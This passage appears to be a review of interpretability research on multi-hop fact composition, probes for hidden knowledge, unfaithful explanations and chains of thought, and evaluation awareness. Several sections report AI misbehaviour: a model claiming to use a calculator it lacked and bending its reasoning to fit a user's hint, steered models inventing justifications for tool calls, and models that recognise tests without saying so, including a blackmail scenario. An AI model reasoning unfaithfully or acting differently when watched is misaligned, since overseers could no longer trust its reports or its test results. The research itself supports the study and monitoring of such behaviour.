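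The order in which entities became decodable was more informative. On average, the bridge first appeared at the word "Imagine" in an earlier layer than the answer did at the end of the question. When Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the bridge appeared at layer 8.9 on average and the answer at layer 13.5. When it failed, the bridge appeared later, at layer 11.9. Biran and colleagues concluded that models identify the bridge in their lower layers and use it in their upper ones. "Hopping too late" refers to the bridge arriving so late that the remaining layers may no longer hold the fact about it that the model needs.

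### Back-patching and the best of 500 tries

If this explanation is right and the model identifies Lennon too late to look up his spouse, moving the late activation back to an earlier layer should give it another chance. Biran and colleagues call this back-patching. They save an activation from a later layer, run the same question again, insert the activation at the same word in an earlier layer, and let the forward pass continue. The model processes its own intermediate result a second time, without any outside information.

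Back-patching produced the right answer in 32 to 66% of the failures. But a failure counted as repaired if any pair of layers worked, and the researchers identified that pair only after seeing the results. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs in which the source is later than the target. If each pair had one chance in a thousand of producing the right answer by accident, and the pairs were independent, then the chance of at least one success would be

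1 − 0.999⁴⁹⁶ ≈ 0.39

In Llama 3 8B, back-patching at the word "Imagine" and its counterparts repaired 38.8% of failures. A calculation that treats layer pairs as independent overestimates how many repairs chance would produce, because neighbouring layers behave alike. It still shows that a large repair rate can arise from a tiny effect per pair.

The same rule explains why back-patching kept 100% of the correct answers correct. This means only that, for each answer, at least one pair left it correct, and a typical pair may have made many of them wrong.

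A fair control would choose one pair of layers using half of the questions and test it on the other half, including questions the model had already answered correctly. It would also insert activations from unrelated questions, to see how often any disturbance at those layers produces the right name. If the explanation is correct, the pair chosen in advance should still repair a good share of failures, and unrelated activations should not. Biran and colleagues leave the choice of layers to future work and acknowledge that back-patching is not yet a practical method. They did find that successes cluster, with moves from a high layer to a low one working best at the end of the question. This is evidence against pure luck, but changes in low layers can also alter the output most. The repair figure is best read as an upper limit on what rerouting could fix.

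### Dallas, Texas, Austin

To test whether the model's answer depends on Lennon in particular, researchers have to replace the bridge with another one. Decoding Lennon or moving an activation doesn't test this. Lindsey and colleagues replaced a bridge in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin".

In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The Texas features combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". The researchers then suppressed groups of features in the model itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for naming a capital largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model give answers that were not capitals.

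Next, they ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and identified the features for California. They then suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not have produced that answer. Inserting features for places that are not US states also worked in some cases but required a stronger intervention, perhaps because those places fit less well into a mechanism for states.

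The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas. Combining facts and taking a shortcut can therefore both contribute to the same answer, so a behavioural test that classifies each answer as one or the other will misdescribe such cases. However, this evidence comes from a single well-known fact in one model, and the example was chosen because the method worked on it.

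Khandelwal and Pavlick found that the balance between the two routes depends on the task. They applied the model's final output step to activations from its middle layers to see which words those activations made most likely. When Llama 3 3B had to give the Spanish for a word's antonym, the English antonym appeared first. For "bogus", "authentic" appeared before "auténtico". When the model had to give the birth year of a film's director, it could answer correctly even when the director could not be decoded. In most examples, the intermediate answer was either clearly decodable or clearly not. Across tasks, accuracy was only weakly related to whether the intermediate answer could be decoded (r² = 0.22), so failing to find one is poor evidence that the model will fail.

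### When the answer becomes decodable before the bridge

If a model works through a chain of facts in order, each bridge entity should become decodable at an earlier layer than the answer that depends on it. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Patchscopes, using only questions of up to four hops that the models answered correctly. The table shows the average layer at which each entity first became decodable.

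| Model and question | First bridge, at the subject | Final answer, at the last word |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, two hops | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| GPT-J, three hops | 3.60 | 5.05 |
| GPT-J, four hops | 5.37 | 9.47 |
| Llama 3 8B, two hops | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| Llama 3 8B, three hops | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| Llama 3 8B, four hops | 5.61 | 4.24 |

The last row shows the reverse order, which Liu and colleagues call layer-order inversion. It is also common in individual questions. Among those where both entities could be detected in Llama 3, the answer came first in 37% of two-hop, 46% of three-hop and 70% of four-hop questions. They conclude that the lower layers recall many related facts at once, including the likely answer, and attention in the upper layers selects among them, rather than the model resolving the chain step by step.

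In the averages, however, the inversion occurs in only one of the two models and only at four hops. It also depends on the earliest success among many attempts, so one chance success in a low layer can move the answer ahead of the bridge. Liu and colleagues warn that Patchscopes tends to produce common countries and cities when it reads low layers. After they removed the 90% of outputs least similar to the question, the four-hop averages were almost equal, at 5.76 for the answer and 5.93 for the bridge.

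One of their interventions helps show how much the early answer matters. They added noise to the subject of the question, saved the resulting activations, and inserted these one at a time into a normal run. In GPT-J, corrupting low layers at the last few words reduced the probability of the right answer more than corrupting the subject did. In Llama 3, the model with the inversion, corrupting those layers had much less effect. The early answer in Llama 3 may therefore have little influence on the output. Or it may not depend on the subject at all, so noise in the subject would leave it unchanged. In that case, it would be a guess from the wording of the question, the kind of shortcut that Yang and colleagues tried to exclude.

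These results undermine the order of decoding as evidence for step-by-step inference, which is a main support for Biran and colleagues' account. They don't show that models answer long chains without intermediate steps. Back-patching can't settle the dispute either, because Liu and colleagues can also explain why it works. On their account, inserting a late activation into a low layer makes the model more likely to recall the answer there.

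### Which facts a model can combine

Teaching a model facts that nobody has written about excludes shortcuts completely. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained four models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts, for example that Russ is married to Hay and Hay was born in a city called Showing. Each fact appeared in thirty paraphrases. For some families, the training also included the two-hop question so the models could learn the task.

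The models answered questions about the single facts nearly perfectly. When they could reason in writing, they also did well at naming the birthplace of Russ's spouse. Without written reasoning, their accuracy on new families was no better than chance. Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave the correct city about the same probability as a random one. This seems to strongly support the original conclusion that models do not compose facts.

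But the failure depended on how the models had learned the facts. Llama 3 8B could sometimes combine two facts when both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. It could also combine one invented fact with one it already knew. For example, the researchers taught it that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created her favourite language. Across 17 sets of such facts, it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly. No text could have linked Nadia to Scala's creator, so the model must have combined the two facts itself. This is the most trustworthy evidence against the original conclusion, and it comes entirely from behavioural tests.

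Balesni and colleagues also tested the idea that models store facts in the wrong order. If the second fact is stored in a lower layer than the first, the model can't use it in time. If storage were random, about half of the pairs would be in the right order and accuracy should be near 50%, but it was at chance. They then forced the right order by training the first facts only into layers 0 to 12 of Llama 3 and the second facts only into layers 12 to 24, but the model still could not combine them.

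They could not explain why one familiar fact makes such a difference, but two studies from 2026 suggest a reason. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer model from scratch on 40,000 invented facts. In the training data, 95% of the facts appeared both on their own and in two-hop questions, and the other 5% appeared only on their own. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had appeared in other two-hop questions, even when the first had not. If the second fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance throughout training.

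The lower layers identified the bridge correctly in both cases, so Zhang and colleagues trace the failure to what the upper layers had learned. When a model answers a question about a single fact, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only pass it on to the output, so the upper layers never learn to look up that fact starting from a bridge. A modified model that sends its activations through the same layers twice can use whatever those layers have learned in both steps. It correctly answered 97% of the questions in which only the second fact had been absent from composed training, and 84% of those in which both facts had been absent.

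This is much stronger evidence for the idea behind back-patching than the back-patching results themselves. The modified model had a single fixed design and was tested on a complete test set, with no layers chosen after the fact. The result also explains why forcing facts into the right layers did not help Llama 3, because the upper layers had learned the second facts only from questions that named the person, never from an internal bridge. It fits the results for Nadia too, since Scala's creator had probably appeared in many combinations in the model's training data. However, an eight-layer model trained on artificial symbols may not fail for the same reason as GPT-4o.

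Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found a similar limit with ordinary sentences. They trained GPT-2 models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each of whom had a friend and an enemy. A model trained only on the biographies answered 97% of single-fact questions but only about 1% of two-hop questions, such as when someone's closest friend was born. When the training data also included statements about some of the people that combined two facts, the model answered up to 76% of unseen two-hop questions about those people, but still only 1 or 2% of those about everyone else.

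The added text helped only if some of it left out the bridge, which here is the friend. Statements that always named the friend before giving the friend's birthday had no effect by themselves, presumably because the model never had to find the friend internally. Karmim and colleagues infer that the models learned associations about particular people instead of a general ability to combine facts. That may be right for models of this size, but the people outside the composed training were linked only to one another, so both facts in every question about them were unpractised. The experiment didn't test questions in which only the first fact was unpractised.

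### Scores without written reasoning

The largest models now combine separately learned facts far more often than these experiments suggest. In January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions without written reasoning. A typical question was which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. The facts were unlikely to appear together in any text, and always giving the most common answer would have scored under 5%. On the same questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 31% and 7%, and the much older GPT-4 scored 9.7% and 3.9%. All three models scored at or near chance on four-hop questions. Newer models have since replaced Gemini 3 Pro, so the current limit is probably higher.

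Users can't switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, so the test started the answer for the model and marked any response that came with reasoning as wrong. The model may still have done some hidden reasoning, but that would probably have helped with four-hop questions too, and the model failed those.

The best scores also relied on filler, the numbers from 1 to 300 placed after the question. Filler contains no information about the answer, yet without it Gemini 3 Pro's scores fell to 46% and 18%. Repeating the question several times helped other models similarly. These models can therefore do more than their failures without such help suggest. Filler gives a model more positions to compute at but no extra layers, so running out of layers can't be the whole reason for the failures.

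Small models can struggle to combine facts even when they don't have to recall them. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which the prompt lists three people's birth years and who was born in the same year as whom, then asks for a birth year that takes one such link to work out. Guessing would score 33%. Models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of their advantage over guessing. Claude Opus 4.5, by contrast, made no mistakes on two-hop and three-hop questions when the prompt contained tables of all the relevant facts and repeated the question.

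## Knowledge that a model holds but does not state

Models that failed to combine two facts could usually state each fact on its own. A model may also hold a fact that it doesn't state even when asked directly. Testing for this requires a measure of knowledge that applies to both outputs and activations.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) propose such a measure in *Inside-Out*. They define a model's knowledge of a fact as the degree to which some score computed from the model ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. They prefer this to checking a single answer because a model's answer can change with the phrasing of the question or the method of picking tokens. Earlier work on "truth directions" trained probes to sort single statements into true and false, but a model can register that one answer is wrong without knowing the right one.

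### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Let A be the set of correct answers to a question q, in all their wordings, and B a set of plausible wrong answers. For a scoring function S,

K_q = (1 / |A × B|) Σ 1[S(q, a) > S(q, b)]

The sum is over every pair of a correct answer a and a wrong answer b. The bracket is 1 if the correct answer scores higher and 0 otherwise. K is the average of K_q over all phrasings of the question. The strict form, K*, is 1 if K equals 1 and 0 otherwise.

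Suppose the question is "What is the capital of France?" and two scoring functions give these invented values.

| Answer | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|
| Paris (correct) | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| The city of Paris (correct) | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Lyon | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Marseille | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| London | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Two correct and three incorrect answers make six pairs. Under the first score, "Paris" ranks above Marseille and London but below Lyon, while "The city of Paris" ranks above only London. K is therefore 3/6, or 0.5, and K* is 0. Under the second score, the correct answer ranks higher in all six pairs, so K and K* are both 1.

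External scores use only the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens. One is the probability that the model writes the answer when given the question, with or without a correction for length. Another, P(True), is the probability that the model assigns to the word "True" when shown a question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer is correct. An internal score may also use the model's activations. Gekhman and colleagues trained a linear probe on activations from question–answer pairs to predict whether the answer was right. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if an internal score gives a clearly higher average K than any external score.

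The researchers tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions, each asking for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from each model and added the correct answer if it was missing.

The probe's average K was higher than that of every external score in all 12 combinations of model and question type. The relative gap averaged 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. P(True) was always the best external score, and Llama's gap was small mainly because P(True) worked well for it, as Llama could often confirm a name that it was unlikely to write.

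The definition compares the internal score with every possible external score, but the study tested only three, so a better way of reading the outputs could shrink the gap.

One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine also called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761. K was 0.375 by answer probability and 0.625 by P(True). The probe ranked both correct answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", above all four wrong ones, so its K was 1. But it scored "Volvo" at 0.080 and "BMW Group" at 0.065, and it gave both correct answers less than an even chance of being right. A model can therefore have perfect knowledge in the sense of K* even when the probe scores a correct answer only slightly above a wrong one and doesn't judge any answer correct.

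### Answers that never came up in 1,000 attempts

For 7.2% of questions, none of the model's 1,000 samples was correct and the model gave the correct answer a probability below 0.01, but the probe still ranked that answer above every wrong one. Gekhman and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue.

The probe, however, reads activations that the model computes after the researchers have shown it the candidate answer, so the result doesn't show that "Volvo Buses" was decodable while the model was trying to answer. The name ranked first among those shown to the model, which is closer to recognising a name on a list than to having it in mind and failing to say it.

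The probe may also have learned partly to prefer names in the style of the source database. Its correct training examples all matched the database's wording exactly, while its incorrect ones were random samples drawn at a setting that favours unlikely text. The correct answers that the researchers added by hand are also in the database's style, so the probe may favour them partly for that reason. Researchers could test this by also adding the database's names for wrong people and companies.

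When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to pick the best of the 1,000 samples, average accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. It would have reached 32.0% if the samples had always included the correct answer. The probe therefore helps, but most of the potential gain depends on someone supplying the correct answer.

### A verdict lost at the last step

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, traced a judgement from a model's activations to its answer and concluded that the knowledge was not hidden. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, the premises of a logical argument and asked it to say, YES or NO, whether a candidate conclusion followed. The model answered YES for all 1,200 conclusions, though only half were valid. Each invalid conclusion differed from a valid one by a single edit, such as an added negation.

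A linear probe distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964 on argument structures absent from its training. The AUC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen valid conclusion higher than a randomly chosen invalid one, so guessing gives 0.5. So far, the case looks like a striking example of hidden knowledge.

The researchers then examined the last step before the answer. A model gives every token a raw score, called a logit, before it converts the scores into probabilities. They computed the margin

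m = logit(YES) − logit(NO)

A model that has to choose between YES and NO answers YES whenever the margin m is above zero. This margin, which can be measured without a probe, separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.887. Its average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Invalid conclusions lowered the margin, but it was still positive on every trial, so the model never chose NO.

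Such a readout is miscalibrated. Its output scores rank the cases well, but the cut-off that turns scores into answers is in the wrong place. If a valid conclusion has a margin of 3.5 and an invalid one 2.4, a cut-off at zero gives YES for both, while a cut-off at 2.9 gets both right. Villuri and colleagues fitted the cut-off on 29 of their 30 argument structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. The probe's accuracy was 89.8%, so moving the cut-off closed about 31 of the 40 percentage points between the model's accuracy and the probe's.

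Putting four worked examples in the prompt had much the same effect. The average margin moved to almost zero, the ranking of the conclusions changed little, and accuracy rose to about 82%.

The gap between probe and margin shrank in larger models of the same family.

| Measure | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of free answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
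| Accuracy with a fitted cut-off | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The largest model's free answers were worse than the mid-sized model's because in 113 of 1,200 cases it wrote neither YES nor NO.

A default towards "yes" also distorts other tests of reasoning. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) separates this default from the signal from the individual problem. For questions about whether one thing is in front of or behind another, the default measured 1.58 and the signal 0.63.

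A better cut-off does not fix every error. A probe still recovered the right verdict for 63.4% of the 82 conclusions that the 4-billion-parameter model misjudged. When the model had to answer with arbitrary letters instead of words, its margin had an AUC of 0.03 under one ordering of the options. The margin ranked almost every pair the wrong way round, which no cut-off can correct.

The cut-off also doesn't explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found. Moving it shifts every score by the same amount, which can't change the order of two answers, and K depends only on their order. They also used P(True) to rank answers, which requires no cut-off. The equivalent of their gap in the Qwen models is the difference between the probe and the margin, which is 0.076 in the smallest model and 0.008 in the largest. Those differences are small, but they come from a task that gives the premises in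 the prompt, so they are weak evidence about recalling facts such as who made an obscure bus. Miscalibration explains why a model answers YES to everything, but not why Gemma's activations rank "Volvo Buses" above "BMW Group" when its P(True) scores them equally.

### When every word competes

When a model has to name something, the right word competes with the whole vocabulary, so there is no single cut-off to move. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, studied this competition in eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Unlike Gekhman and colleagues, they read the activations just before the model began its answer, without showing it any candidate answers. In a substantial fraction of failures, the first token of the right answer was more strongly decodable than the first tokens of other answers to the same kind of question, but a different token scored highest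 at the output.

The researchers then raised the support for the right token in the final layer to the level typical of cases the model got right. In most of the models, this made the right token rank first in the majority of the cases the model had got wrong. But they had to know the right answer to make this edit, so the result shows that the output step can be overridden and doesn't show that the model could have found the answer by itself. Even with the first token corrected, most full answers were still wrong.

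In another experiment, the researchers looked for questions that a model answered correctly in one prompt format and wrongly in another, and moved activations from the successful run into the failing one. The transferred activations supported the right answer, and that support lasted through the rest of the forward pass. This is better evidence of knowledge, because the support came from the model's own activations, which the researchers only moved.

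### Valid or merely plausible

To judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises, a model has to apply rules afresh to each argument. Qwen3-0.6B's activations suggest that it did some of this reasoning. Villuri and colleagues found that probes for validity reached an AUC of at most 0.60 on the first four layers, but about 0.95 by layer 16. If the probes had been working out validity from the words alone, they should have succeeded on the early layers too.

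Further tests showed that the probe relied partly on cues other than validity. With the premises removed, a probe could still separate valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.817. Validity can't be determined without the premises, so the probe must have used features of the conclusions themselves, for instance how plausible they sounded. The researchers controlled for this with conclusions that kept the same words but swapped who did what to whom. On these, the AUC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. The model does represent something about validity, but the headline figure of 0.964 overstates how much.

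*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) adds causal evidence. People tend to accept a bad argument if they believe its conclusion, and all ten models in the study showed a similar bias when they answered without written reasoning. Validity and plausibility each had a direction in the activations, and the two directions were aligned. Steering along either direction biased the models' judgements of the other property. The validity direction therefore affects the models' answers, but it doesn't represent validity alone, so it would be wrong to call it the models' knowledge of logic.

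Plausibility biased the models less when they reasoned in writing before answering. On a scale where zero means that plausibility has no influence, their scores fell from between 0.063 and 0.418 to between −0.006 and 0.147, and all of them exceeded 89% accuracy with written reasoning. The models could therefore do better on the same arguments than their immediate answers suggested.

*Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) reports a similar mismatch on causal questions whose evidence contradicts common sense. A probe was about 97% accurate at recovering the answer that the evidence supported, but the models' own yes-or-no answers were right only about half the time.

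A successful steering experiment still needs controls. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) fitted a steering direction to a hint that named a wrong answer, then fitted another after scrambling the labels for which answer the hint had named. The scrambled direction reproduced 61 to 76% of the original effect. A probe can also be accurate without providing a good direction for steering. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a probe distinguished true premises from false ones with an accuracy of 0.77, but its direction was a poor way to change the falsehoods the model wrote.

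### Does the model know the answer, or does the probe?

A linear probe is too simple to contain the facts in question. The probe in *Inside-Out* never saw the test facts during training, and its few thousand weights could not store details such as who makes a particular bus. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from OLMo 2, a family of models whose training text is public. Probes separated right from wrong on rare facts with 84% accuracy, while the models expressed only 54% of those facts. When the models received no worked examples, probe scores ranged from 71 to 83% on facts in the training text and from 51 to 64% on events after it. A probe that supplied the answers itself should have done equally well on both. The researchers had kept only later events that the models consistently got wrong, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair, but the drop is what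 one would expect if the facts came from the model.

A probe can still succeed for reasons unrelated to the property it is meant to detect. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo (2026) reports that a probe's accuracy fell from 100% to chance after differences in source, number of options and response length were removed.

One good control keeps the text fixed and changes only the question. In *Legible Failures* (2026), each prompt assigned obligations to several entities and then asked about one of them. A probe that only detected which obligations the text mentioned would give the same answer whichever entity the question named. In 15 of 16 models, the probe's output tracked the entity named in the question more often than chance. This signal was also present on trials that the model failed.

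These controls can show that the information comes from the model, but they don't settle whether the model knows the answer, because the researchers' labelled examples determine which of the many distinctions in the activations the probe picks out. How much researchers must supply varies a great deal between studies. To raise the right token in the final layer, they need the answer itself, and to train a probe, they need many labelled examples. Correcting the YES answers of Qwen3-0.6B took a single number, which Villuri and colleagues could set without any labels, knowing only that half of the conclusions were valid.

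It is reasonable to say that the Qwen model could tell many valid conclusions from invalid ones, since it acted on the difference after seeing four examples in the prompt. We can't yet say that Gemma knew the answer "Volvo Buses". Its activations favour the name once someone has supplied it, but the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

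## Stated reasoning and unstated decisions

The simplest way to find out how a model reached an answer is to ask it. The reply is also behaviour, since the model predicts it token by token like any other text, but readers often take both such replies and chains of thought as evidence of the process behind the answer.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) call an explanation faithful if the internal states it describes contributed to the output in the way described. An explanation is correct if it gives valid steps to the right answer, whether or not the speaker took them, and sincere if the speaker believes it. People can give sincere explanations that aren't faithful. In an experiment that Šekrst and Geld describe, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the researchers sometimes secretly swapped the chosen face for the other.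 Many participants didn't notice and gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected.

### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues found a correct but unfaithful explanation when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. The attribution graph shows two parallel paths. One uses features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, and estimates that the sum is near 92. The other handles only the last digits. It includes a feature that works like an entry in a memorised addition table, responding to a 6 and a 9 and promoting numbers ending in 5. Together the paths give the right answer, because 95 is the only number between 87 and 97 that ends in 5.

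When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, its answer described the method children learn at school, which is to add the ones to make 15, carry the 1 and then add the tens. The graph shows the two parallel paths instead.

The mismatch isn't visible from outside, because the answer is right and the explanation is valid arithmetic that leads to it. Further sums wouldn't expose it as long as the model got them right, because both methods give the same results. Even a wrong answer might not show which method the model used, since forgetting to carry the 1 gives 85, and so does getting the last digit right but estimating the sum at 89.

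The evidence for the two paths is good but incomplete. The feature for 6 and 9 is also active when the model predicts the publication year of volume 36 of a journal, which it can calculate as 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced that feature with one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, so the model does use the feature to compute last digits. But the graph could be missing a third path that does carry the one.

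Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a different process. The model therefore need not have been insincere, and there is no sign that it had a more accurate account and withheld it.

A chain of thought could be more faithful than an explanation given afterwards, because the model can use what it has written. In one example, the graph showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku computed the square root it claimed to compute. In another, the model needed the cosine of 23423, which it can't calculate directly. It claimed to have used a calculator, though it didn't have one, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. When the user suggested a final answer of 4, the model worked backwards and reported a cosine of 0.8, because its next step was to multiply by 5.

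A behavioural test supported this reading. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model changed its reasoning about the cosine to reach it, but still computed the square root correctly. A reader who saw only one of these responses could easily be misled, but comparing several shows which answers depend on the hint.

### Reasoning that continues after the answer is available

A chain of thought may also present a question as open when the model could already answer it. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, call this performative reasoning. They studied two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, on the multiple-choice tests MMLU, which mostly requires recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science problems.

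At successive points in each chain of thought, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

- A probe read the activations from the text so far. It combined information from many positions, because probes that read a single position did little better than chance.
- In forced answering, the researchers cut the reasoning short and made the model choose an option.
- A second language model read the text so far and reported which answer the reasoning had settled on, if any.

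If the probe is accurate from the start and the reader becomes accurate only later, the model has probably had its answer for some time without stating it. The performativity score is the difference between how fast the reader's accuracy improves and how fast the probe's does, averaged over the chain of thought. The researchers computed a second score using forced answering instead of the probe.

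| Model and test | Probe compared with reader | Forced answer compared with reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Forced answering is a behavioural test, and its results agree with the probe's, so the conflict here is between two kinds of behaviour: what the model writes when left alone and what it answers when interrupted. The agreement also makes it unlikely that the probe computed the answers itself. But a score near zero means only that the two methods improved at the same rate, so a reader that lagged behind the probe by a constant amount would also score zero.

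When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant, it wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe gave one option a probability above 90% throughout. On a question about Python 3, by contrast, the probe at first predicted an answer that would be right in Python 2. Its prediction changed when the model wrote about the difference between the versions.

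"Theater" is a loaded word for the first case. A model that could have answered early was not necessarily pretending to deliberate, since someone who is fairly sure of an answer may still have good reason to check it. *Drop the Act* (Parekh and Goyal, 2026) separates three questions that are easy to confuse. Temporal faithfulness concerns whether a model keeps writing after its answer is recoverable, logical faithfulness whether the written premises entail the answer, and causal faithfulness whether the written steps caused the computation. Forced answering addresses only temporal faithfulness.

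Forcing a model to answer early can also make it seem to commit sooner than it does. Parekh and Goyal define the moment of commitment as the first step at which a forced answer is correct. On a question with four options, a model that guessed independently at each of the first three steps would have about a 58% chance (1 − 0.75³) of being right at least once. Boppana and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring accuracy at every point instead of looking for the first success.

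The researchers also found evidence that much of the later text is unnecessary. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident cut token use on MMLU by 68% and kept 97% of the original accuracy. Expressions of doubt, however, do seem to carry information. Steps in which the model reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden realisation made up 2.0% of steps in responses where the probe was highly confident throughout, and 4.5% in other responses. Neither changes in the text nor changes in the probe's prediction consistently came first.

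### An early leaning or an early decision

Some information about a model's eventual choice is available even before it writes any reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on two benchmarks to study whether a model would call an external tool, such as a search function, or respond without one. A linear probe applied just before the reasoning began predicted the choice with an AUC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three.

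To test whether this signal affects the choice, they steered the models with the difference between the average activations before responses with and without a tool. They report that this changed the decision in 7 to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark. The highest rate came from steering GLM-Z1-9B towards tools on one benchmark. The same steering changed at most 21% of its decisions on the other benchmark. Steering with a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task did not change any decisions.

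When steering changed a model's choice, the reasoning often adapted to fit, so a reader who saw only that reasoning would not learn what had caused the choice. Asked to play the song "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't. Under steering, it reasoned that it should set the volume to 100. In one set of 58 cases where steering switched a model to using a tool, two language models acting as judges agreed that 53 relied on invented facts or intentions.

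Esakkiraja and colleagues describe the early signal as an encoded decision, but it may be only a leaning, which makes one outcome more likely and leaves the reasoning to settle it. A decision would settle the outcome unless something reopened the question. The early prediction differed from the prediction at the end of the reasoning in just under 20% of cases. The probe also became less accurate shortly after the reasoning began and recovered later.

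The prompt often largely determines the choice, which makes the high early accuracy less surprising. Some requests in one benchmark come with no tools, and a probe could predict the response to those without detecting any decision. The steering also doesn't isolate the period before the reasoning. The researchers computed the steering direction from activations in that period, but applied it while the model processed the prompt and throughout its response, so it could have changed the choice at any point.

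A better test would steer the model only before its first word, or leave the early activations alone and replace the reasoning that follows. If the action then followed the new reasoning, the early signal was a leaning rather than a decision. Until someone runs such a test, "leaning" is the safer description, because being able to decode a choice early doesn't show when the model makes it. Rhymes, similarly, could be decoded at a line break where the model didn't use them.

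### Recognising a test without saying so

An unstated judgement matters most when it changes what an evaluation measures. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and good behaviour in a test they have recognised is weaker evidence of how they would treat real users.

Developers usually check a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognises it is being evaluated. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute showing that this can be misleading. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. But when the institute asked the models afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of the evaluations and Opus 4.5 only 12.5%. However, asking afterwards may prompt a model to notice something it had missed.

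Natural language autoencoders, the paired networks that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used to study planned rhymes, offer a way to look for recognition without asking. With V for the describing network, R for the rebuilding one and h for the activation, training minimises the average of

‖h − R(V(h))‖²

so a description earns credit for helping R recover the activation. For three Claude models, the rebuilt activations captured 60 to 80% of the variation in the originals.

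In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer who planned to replace it was having an affair, which gave it a chance to blackmail the engineer. It declined, and its reasoning in that response never mentioned a test. But a description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure this recognition more widely, the researchers described activations at 50 random tokens in each response and flagged the response if any description referred to a test. The method flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned being tested. It also flagged two of 50 real coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. This comparison with real use is essential because, with 50 tokens checked per response, a false-alarm rate of only one in a thousand per token would flag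 about 5% of responses.

As expected, the measure also rose when the researchers steered the model towards recognising a test and fell when they steered it away. When they rewrote prompts to look more realistic, it fell or stayed the same in all 11 evaluations, though some of the differences were small enough to be noise.

### What happens when recognition is suppressed

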